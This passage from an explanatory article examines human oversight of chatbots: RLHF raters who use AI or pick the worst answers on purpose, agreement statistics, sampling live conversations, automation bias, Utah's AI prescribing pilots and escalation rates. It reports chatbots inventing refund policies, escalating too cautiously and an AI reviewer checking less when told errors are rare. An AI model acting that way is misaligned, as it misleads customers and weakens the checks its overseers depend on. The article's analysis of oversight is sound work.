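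These choices also affect which conversations raters see. People with the most to hide have the most reason to opt out, so some of the conversations where a bad reply would do the most harm are probably missing. Conversations with business chatbots like the kettle shop's are usually missing too, because OpenAI uses API data to improve its models only if the company chooses to share it.

### Raters who use AI, and one who chose the worst answers

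Some of the contractors OpenAI pays for human judgement have submitted a chatbot's output instead. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who work on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. All three spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press, but Cox also obtained internal rules that ban using AI for the work.

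Some contractors check the work of others. They aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, because it is considered unreliable, and they can't use Grammarly or AI translation themselves. To spot AI use, they look for repetitive wording, frequent dashes and suspiciously quick work, and judge the overall pattern. They don't tell a suspected contractor which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

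This should catch people who paste in a chatbot's written critique. It is much less likely to catch someone who asks a chatbot which reply is better, waits ten minutes and enters a score, because a score contains no writing to examine. The number of people caught is therefore a poor measure of how many do it. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but nobody has published a proper count.

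Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply.

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, described sabotaging the ratings by choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

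Simple arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. The table shows what happens in a thousand comparisons between an honest reply and a flattering one if a fifth of the raters stop doing the job properly. Conscientious raters are assumed to choose the honest reply 55% of the time.

| What a fifth of the raters do | Share of choices for the honest reply |
|---|---|
| Rate conscientiously | 55% |
| Choose at random | 54% |
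| Deliberately pick the reply they think is worse | 53% |
| Ask a chatbot that always prefers the flattering reply | 44% |

Random choices and scattered sabotage weaken the majority without reversing it. The chatbot does more damage because the raters who use it all make the same choice. A chatbot that always preferred the honest reply would raise the share to 64%, so AI use doesn't necessarily make ratings worse, but the developer doesn't know whether it is making them better or worse. Developers also use human labels to find their AI judges' mistakes. If a similar model produced some of those labels, the judge will appear to agree with people more often than it does.

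### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Raters who do their own work may have too little time or knowledge to do it well. The most detailed complaints come from people who rate Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi.

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, such as a specialised question about cardiology. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which follows a TechCrunch report based on internal correspondence, reports that Google then stopped letting raters skip prompts for this reason. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't.

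A rater who knows nothing about cardiology can judge whether an answer is clear and addresses the question, and a patient might value both. But if that rater's score goes into the training data alongside a cardiologist's, a clear answer that gives the wrong dose will look better than it should.

Bansal (2025) interviewed named and anonymous GlobalLogic raters for the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. The raters described a time limit that shrank from 30 minutes a task to 15, guidelines that kept changing, and work on subjects they knew little about. One rater, who was not an expert, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

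A survey suggests that such complaints are common in the industry. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those surveyed, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with an estimated completion time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, less than a third of what Project Lily's reviewer reported. The union campaigns on these conditions, and the sample is small and covers several kinds of data work, so the percentages may not hold for chatbot raters generally.

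Ricardo Levario, one of the most prominent critics, has spoken under his own name. He led a team of GlobalLogic "super-raters" and had a background in education that was useful for the work, according to The Nation (2025). Subcontractors hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a labour complaint about a new GlobalLogic policy on "social spaces". Levario said the company had introduced the policy after he circulated a union survey on pay and conditions. Raters who fear for their jobs may be slow to point out that a guideline makes no sense.

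Google told the Guardian that suppliers employ the raters, and that ratings are one of many combined measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's assessment of its chatbot more than they would change the chatbot itself. Google's statement is hard to reconcile with The Nation's account of Levario's job, which included rewriting AI replies and writing detailed instructions for training Google's products.

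### Measuring agreement

Developers usually can't check every rating against the truth, so they give the same replies to two or more raters and measure how often the raters agree. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time when choosing between replies. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to check their AI judge, corrects for luck with this formula:

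κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two raters have each checked the same 1,000 replies for violations of a guideline:

| | Second rater found a violation | Second rater found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater found a violation | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First rater found none | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Two raters check 1,000 replies for violations and agree on 940, or 94%. But each rater finds a violation in only 5% of replies, and two people who marked 5% at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Despite the 94% overall agreement, when one of these raters finds a violation, the other agrees only 40% of the time.

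If raters choose between two replies that are equally likely to win, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. The InstructGPT raters' 73% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.46, higher than the other pair's despite the lower percentage. Kappa also depends on how common violations are, so comparing it between an easy dataset and a difficult one can mislead.

On a seven-point scale like Project Lily's, plain kappa treats a six and a seven as the same amount of disagreement as a one and a seven. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. But a gap may not matter at all if one reviewer always scores a point lower than another. The two never agree exactly, but they rank the replies in the same order and would produce the same preference pairs.

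None of these measures shows that the raters are right. Two raters who haven't seen the shop's policy will probably both approve the polite promise of a ninety-day refund, even if it is wrong, and they may agree perfectly on a hundred such replies. A bad guideline can also lead raters to agree on the wrong judgment, as when InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility and the model did not predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

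Pressure to agree can make the figure even less informative. Some GlobalLogic raters had to meet when their scores differed, and one told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Discussion can expose a mistake, but once two raters settle on a score, their ratings are no longer independent. To measure accuracy, a developer has to mix in replies whose correct rating it already knows. This is straightforward when the reply involves arithmetic or a returns policy, but much harder when it is a letter of condolence.

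### Three annotators at Meta

Hiring three people to rate each reply costs three times as much as hiring one, so developers want to know how much the extra ratings help. Nie and colleagues tested this on Meta's AI characters by having three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair taken from real conversations.

From these choices they made three sets of training data. One kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Another kept every annotator's choice, even when they disagreed. The third kept one randomly picked choice for each pair, as if Meta had paid for only one annotation per pair.

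The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each reply on its own, while a pairwise model reads both replies and picks one. They then tested the models on separate pairs, using either one random annotator's choice or only unanimous choices as the right answer. The table shows how often the models chose correctly.

| Training data | Pointwise, one random choice | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, one random choice | Pairwise, unanimous |
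|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every choice | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random choice per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training on single, noisy choices worked about as well as training on unanimous ones. Individual slips and quirks tend to cancel out over many pairs, as the saboteur's random choices did. But a developer who tested the pointwise model against single choices would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that the training had failed, even though the gain on unanimous pairs was about four percentage points. The pairwise model gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single choices, less than half the gain on unanimous pairs.

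Part of the reason is that pairs on which annotators disagree can dilute the gain. If annotators were unanimous on half the pairs and nothing changed on the rest, a four-point gain on the unanimous half would shrink to two points overall, which can easily go undetected with a modest test set. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore buy one rating per pair for training and three per pair for testing.

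This advice has two limits. Nie and colleagues warn that their annotators were judging engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that factual work may need stricter agreement. Meta was stricter about images, keeping only data on which several reviewers largely agreed. The unanimous pairs were also easier, since even the starting model scored eight points higher on them. A test built from them therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles replies people dispute.

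### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreements between raters have no right answer, so more careful rating would not settle them. If a widower asks a chatbot whether he should sell the house, one rater might prefer a brisk list of costs, and another a reply that first acknowledges his loss. A third might find that acknowledgement intrusive from a machine. All three may have read the replies attentively and followed the guidelines.

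These differences matter more if they follow age, country or politics, because choosing raters then means choosing a standard. Such patterns can't be seen in most safety datasets, which keep only a single label from a few people. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to preserve them. Large groups of raters in the United States and India judged the safety of the same provocative chatbot conversations, with at least 60 ratings for each, and the dataset includes every rating and the rater's background. Researchers can therefore check whether a 70–30 split is random or reflects a difference between older and younger raters.

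For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. The ranking of the models changed depending on whose scores were counted. People chose their own subjects, and those from different backgrounds raised different ones, so some of the variation reflects what they asked about more than which replies they preferred.

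For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies about 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on different groups' ratings then behaved differently. A company that hired mostly men as raters could therefore end up with a chatbot that many women found ruder than the raters did, even if every rater had been careful.

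The usual way to handle such splits is to take a majority vote or train one reward model on everybody's choices. Both hide minority preferences, and training can make the effect much larger, just as it amplifies a slight preference for flattery. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the brisk reply to the widower and 30% the gentle one. If the starting model writes each kind equally often and β, the penalty for drift, is 0.2, then by the same calculation the trained chatbot gives the brisk reply 98.6% of the time and the gentle one in about one conversation in seventy.

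Preference pairs also don't record how strongly a rater preferred the chosen reply. The 70% may have only slightly preferred the brisk reply, while the 30% found it hurtful.

If a group makes up 10% of raters and three randomly chosen raters judge each reply, there is a 73% chance that none of the three belongs to the group. The chance that its members form a majority is less than 3%. A slur that only the group's members recognise will therefore usually pass a majority vote.

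One remedy is to keep raters' disagreement in the training data. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, this reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. Another is to let each user choose a tone, such as gentle or brisk. This works for tone, but tailoring the content of answers is riskier, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model the user's profile made it agree more often when it shouldn't.

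Neither remedy helps if the model never writes the kind of reply a group wants. Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the Community Alignment dataset, found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the replies of 21 leading models. A rater shown four versions of the same brief list can only pick the best one, even if they would prefer a different kind of reply.

A vote among raters is the wrong way to settle many questions. The shop's returns policy and consumer law decide whether the kettle customer gets her money back, whatever most raters would like. A developer first has to separate disagreements about facts, which someone who can look up the answer should settle, from disagreements about taste or values.

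### Who writes the guidelines

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters whose preferences InstructGPT learned were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The eventual users of those customers' products had no direct say.

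Developers now publish more of their standards. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists the company's goals as empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. The company acknowledges that these goals can conflict. A rule against a certain kind of joke might therefore protect users, OpenAI, or both, and a rater can apply it without knowing which.

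OpenAI also says that the public version may leave out some details, though it is meant to be consistent with how the company wants its models to behave. Project Lily's guidance on chefs and emojis became public through a leak. Outsiders can criticise the general principles, but raters work from detailed instructions that often determine what a principle means in practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than a thousand people around the world to judge how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it revised some passages where they didn't. It rejected or postponed other suggestions.

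Anthropic had gone further in an earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the rules that won broad support across groups with different opinions, and trained a model on this public constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. In tests, the model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

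Requiring support from every opinion group protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes, but it also excludes rules that only that minority wants. A group that makes up 2% of a thousand participants has twenty members, who would need to persuade most of the others. Anthropic did not release the experimental model as a product, but it added one principle from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

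## Whether people reading live conversations catch what other checks miss

People can apply a developer's guidelines only to the conversations they read, which on a busy service are a small share of the total. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and a person needs two minutes to read one, reading a day's conversations would take about 33,000 hours, or some 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts. Reading a 1% sample would take about 42 people.

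If a certain failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, there are about 100 cases a day, and a random 1% sample contains one of them on average. The chance that it contains any is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The odds improve quickly if the failure persists. After three days there is a 95% chance that readers have read at least one case, and after a week the chance is above 99.9%. A small random sample is therefore a decent way to discover a lasting fault, as long as the readers recognise it. It does little for the affected customers, because by the end of the week readers will have seen only about seven of the 700 cases, all of them after the reply went out.

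### Choosing which conversations to read

Readers can find more failures in the same hours if they start with risky subjects. If 60 of the day's 100 failures occur in 20,000 conversations about refunds and payments, reading 10,000 of those would turn up about 30 failures instead of one. The other 40 would be scattered among 980,000 conversations that nobody opens. If the company moved a tenth of the reading to a random sample of those, it would miss three of the 30 and find one of the others about every 25 days. Readers would find fewer failures overall, but this is the only way to learn that the list of risky subjects is missing something, such as poetry, which probably nobody at DPD would have included.

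People who use complaints to choose which conversations to read will find only those in which a customer noticed something wrong. The kettle customer doesn't notice anything wrong until the shop refuses her refund.

A company can also have people read the replies that seem least certain, which it can find, for example, by generating each answer several times and flagging those that vary. This would catch a chatbot that sometimes says thirty days and sometimes ninety, but not one that keeps giving the same wrong answer, as New York's MyCity chatbot did to ten journalists in a row.

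None of these selected samples directly gives the failure rate across the service. Thirty failures in 10,000 refund conversations would suggest a rate of 0.3%, even if the overall rate were 0.01%.

### People who approve AI drafts

Pre-send review avoids the sampling problem because someone reads every reply before it goes out, but it only works if that person is willing to disagree with a fluent draft. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a draft in a review queue also takes extra effort, because the reviewer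 usually has to write several sentences instead of clicking once to approve it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly suggestions influence people. They hired 410 crowdworkers to mark themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs, in excerpts from community discussions. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels proposed by a language model. The second group adopted so many of the model's labels that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly.

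The suggestions did not save workers time. On the main set of excerpts, unaided workers took 54 seconds per item and those with suggestions took between 66 and 91, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. They failed the built-in comprehension checks no more often than the unaided group, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Many excerpts could reasonably carry more than one set of labels, so the experiment measures how far people move towards a suggestion, not how many errors they let through.

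Schroeder and colleagues also graded the models against the assisted labels, and the models' scores rose significantly. A company would get similarly inflated results if it checked its AI judge against ratings from staff who had already seen its verdicts.

An experiment with email comes closer to the shop's situation. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people answered emails on a phone after reading a short briefing with facts their replies had to respect, such as a day when they were unavailable or a price below which they would not sell. Only half of the replies that people took from the AI without giving it any instructions followed the briefing, the lowest share for any type of reply. People in a hurry may have been more likely to reply this way, so the AI did not necessarily make them careless. But a clerk with a long queue is also in a hurry, and might likewise miss replies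 that contradict the returns policy.

Clinicians do rather better, at least in deciding which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients, 132 of which clinicians had used. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The clinicians may have rejected many drafts for reasons unrelated to the errors, and they can't have saved much time, since they discarded 92% of the drafts.

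A few kinds of omission were more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so the difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two messages and may be due to chance. A real difference would be plausible, though, because omissions are harder to notice than wrong sentences, since the reader has to think of what is missing.

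How much a reviewer looks up also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, so the results only hint at how people would do. The reviewer checked drafts based on company accounts and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It caught none of the faulty drafts when allowed no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another test, the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts were faulty when 30% were, and it made about seven fewer lookups on average.

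A clerk can come to the same belief through experience. If the shop's chatbot invents a policy once in 2,000 replies and she reviews 200 drafts a day, she will see one invented policy every ten working days on average. After nine days of correct drafts, she has good reason to skim. The shop could test whether she skims by adding drafts with known errors and counting how many she stops. It could also make checking easier by showing the relevant paragraph of the returns policy beside each draft.

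The results are more encouraging when people use AI suggestions while running the conversation themselves. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-service agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality declined slightly.

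Those agents had to deal with the customer's next message, so they had more reason to reject a bad suggestion than a clerk who only approves drafts. But the number of issues resolved per hour doesn't measure how many false statements they stopped, since falsely promising a refund would also resolve an issue quickly.

### Loosening review as evidence builds in Utah

Utah is trying a compromise in which doctors review everything at first and less as results come in. The state can agree to suspend certain rules temporarily so that a company can test a product. Under one such agreement, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels.

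For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the software sends it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies two independent doctors for this stage. If each missed a fifth of the errors and their misses were unrelated, 4% of errors would get past both. For the next 400 patients, the software acts alone and a doctor reviews its decisions every week. After that, a monthly check covers at least 10% of prescriptions.

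The table shows what error rates these stages could detect if each patient has one prescription, the last stage covers 1,000 prescriptions a month, and doctors recognise every error they read.

| Stage | Prescriptions read | Error rate that a clean record rules out (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing any error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, before sending | 100 | Above 3% | 10% |
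| Next 400 patients, afterwards | 400 | Above 0.75% | 33% |
| Monthly sample, one month | 100 | Above 3% | 10% |
| Monthly sample, one year | 1,200 | Above 0.25% | 70% |

The first stage therefore protects those 100 patients and can show that the software isn't grossly unreliable, but it can't show that serious errors are rare. In the last stage, a bad prescription has up to a 90% chance of never reaching a reviewer. That seems acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state also requires review of every reported adverse event, and a severe one sends the service back to full human review. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing and reporting the harm.

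To move to lighter review, a company must show that doctors agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and that it never missed a hard stop, a condition under which it must not prescribe. With only 100 cases, the agreement threshold is a fairly imprecise test. If doctors would agree with 93% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100. The Utah Office of AI Policy set stricter terms for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review before sending, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

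### What doctors found in the refill pilot

In an older Utah pilot, Doctronic's software has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions since January 2026. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the others to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. So in about six of every hundred requests, a doctor held back a renewal that the software had recommended. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

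Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data up to September that journalists obtained. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

These 13 cases are among the more direct evidence that human readers catch what automatic checks miss, because the software has its own rules for calling in a doctor and those rules had apparently not resolved these cases. They are weaker evidence about harm. Nobody knows how many of the 13 patients would otherwise have been harmed, and about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the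 disagreements up to then as minor to moderate risk at most.

The doctors may also have missed things. TechTarget reports that they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who point out that public documents don't show whether the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A reviewer who sees only the patient's answers to the chatbot lacks the same information, so both can approve an unsafe renewal. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed.

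Under the original agreement, Doctronic could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Its list covers about 190 medicines, so that averaged little more than one prescription for each, and reviewers could easily have missed a fault affecting a single drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines.

In April the licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was reasonable in the first phase, but the reason no longer applies to a group of medicines once the software starts sending those refills itself. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has also pointed out that once a system is in use, its maker may change it considerably without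 facing the same scrutiny again, which TechTarget calls "scope creep". Doctors' approval of 250 decisions by one version is much weaker evidence about the next, so an update is a good reason to return to full review for a while.

### A service that scores every call

Hippocratic AI, an American company whose software phones patients about matters such as test preparation and chronic illness, combines most of these methods. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, but its performance figures come from the people who built and sell it.

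More than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 test calls and labelled what went wrong. The company used those labels to train automatic raters, which now score every call for qualities such as coherence, tone and compliance with policy. During a call, more than thirty specialised models assist the one that talks to the patient, checking medicines, test results and whether a person should take over. People also review transcripts and incident reports afterwards.

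The system's form-filling shows directly what human readers add. The software fills in forms from what patients tell it, and other models check its entries. People then rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of live calls. In two periods at the end of 2025, they found at least one field that needed correcting in 0.58% and 0.44% of those calls. At the higher rate, 100,000 calls would include 580 with a mistake that all the automatic checks had missed, and reviewers would find about 15 of them.

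Because the sample was random, the company learned the real error rate and could trace causes. Of the calls with mistakes, 60% failed because of speech recognition or how the software's parts were connected, and the rest because the form-filling model misunderstood. This is good evidence for human audits of a narrow task. A reader can check a date of birth on the form against what the patient said, but it is much harder to judge whether the caller sounded frightened enough to need a nurse.

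### Whether escalation reaches a person in time

Between June and August 2025, the share of Hippocratic AI's connected calls that required a person, either through an immediate transfer or a review within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. Immediate transfers alone fell from 1.22% to 0.26% of calls.

The drop is welcome if the older version was overcautious and worrying if the newer one misses people who need help. The company's own figures support the first explanation, since its error rate for escalation also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, and reviewers classed all of the later errors as harmless. But most calls need no escalation, so if the 0.07% is a share of all calls, it amounts to one error for every 11 escalations, which is less impressive. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how long patients waited after the system called for a person.

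The wait depends on staffing, and it grows faster than the workload. For one clerk, with customers arriving at random and conversations varying widely in length, a standard formula gives:

average wait = (arrivals per hour ÷ capacity per hour) / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

If a clerk can handle six conversations an hour, people wait ten minutes on average when three arrive each hour and 50 minutes when five do. A chatbot that escalates too readily can therefore delay help for the people who need it most, unless urgent cases go first. Doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's escalations overcautious, or roughly nine of every hundred requests.

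Utah's rules address incentives more than the queue. Patients can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason, every pilot must offer a free consultation with a doctor at any hour, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Most businesses do gain from escalating less, because they bought the chatbot to reduce the number of conversations their staff handle.

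In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to someone, but kept the assistant for most enquiries.

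Klarna brought people back to answer customers, not to read the chatbot's drafts, and it published no count of mistakes they caught. Supporters of human review often cite this reversal, but it is better evidence that customers want the option of talking to a person, which Ashley Beauchamp also wanted from DPD.

### When reading is worth the cost

Whether a company should pay someone to read drafts depends on how much a typical failure costs, how common it is and how many failures the reader would stop. Reading pays for itself if the average loss is greater than:

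cost of reading one conversation / (failure rate × share of failures caught)

At $30 an hour, two minutes of a clerk's time cost $1. If the shop's chatbot invents a policy once in 2,000 conversations and she catches half of them, reading everything makes sense only if each invented policy would cost the shop at least $4,000, which is more than it would lose by refunding a kettle. If nearly all the invented policies occur in the 5% of conversations about refunds, reading only those raises the failure rate in her queue to about 1 in 100 and lowers the threshold to $200. With the returns policy open beside the draft, she might catch 90%, which would lower the threshold to about $111.

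That is still more than most kettles cost, so the shop might reasonably spend its money on better instructions for the chatbot and refund the occasional customer. An airline with the same failure rate would decide differently, since Jake Moffatt lost about 650 Canadian dollars over the bereavement fare. The formula should also use the customer's loss, not just the company's expected payout, because most customers never claim.

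With general assistants, the weak point of live review is the share of errors the reader catches. The reader can't inspect the flat in a tenant's letter about damp or see the rash a user asks about. If the reader recognises only one factual error in twenty, the threshold is ten times as high as for a reader who catches half. Some losses also can't sensibly be given a monetary value. When a user may be suicidal, a quick transfer to a person is worth far more than having a clerk approve the chatbot's next draft.

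The number of conversations affects how well the alternatives work, although it isn't in the formula. With a million conversations a day, reviewers reading a 1% sample find a lasting fault within days, and one correction protects everyone who asks later. MyCity received about 36 questions a day and got roughly one in ten wrong. Reviewers reading a 1% sample there would have read one conversation every three days and found a wrong answer about once a month. An official could have read all 36 in a little over an hour, and could have expected to see three or four wrong answers on the first day.
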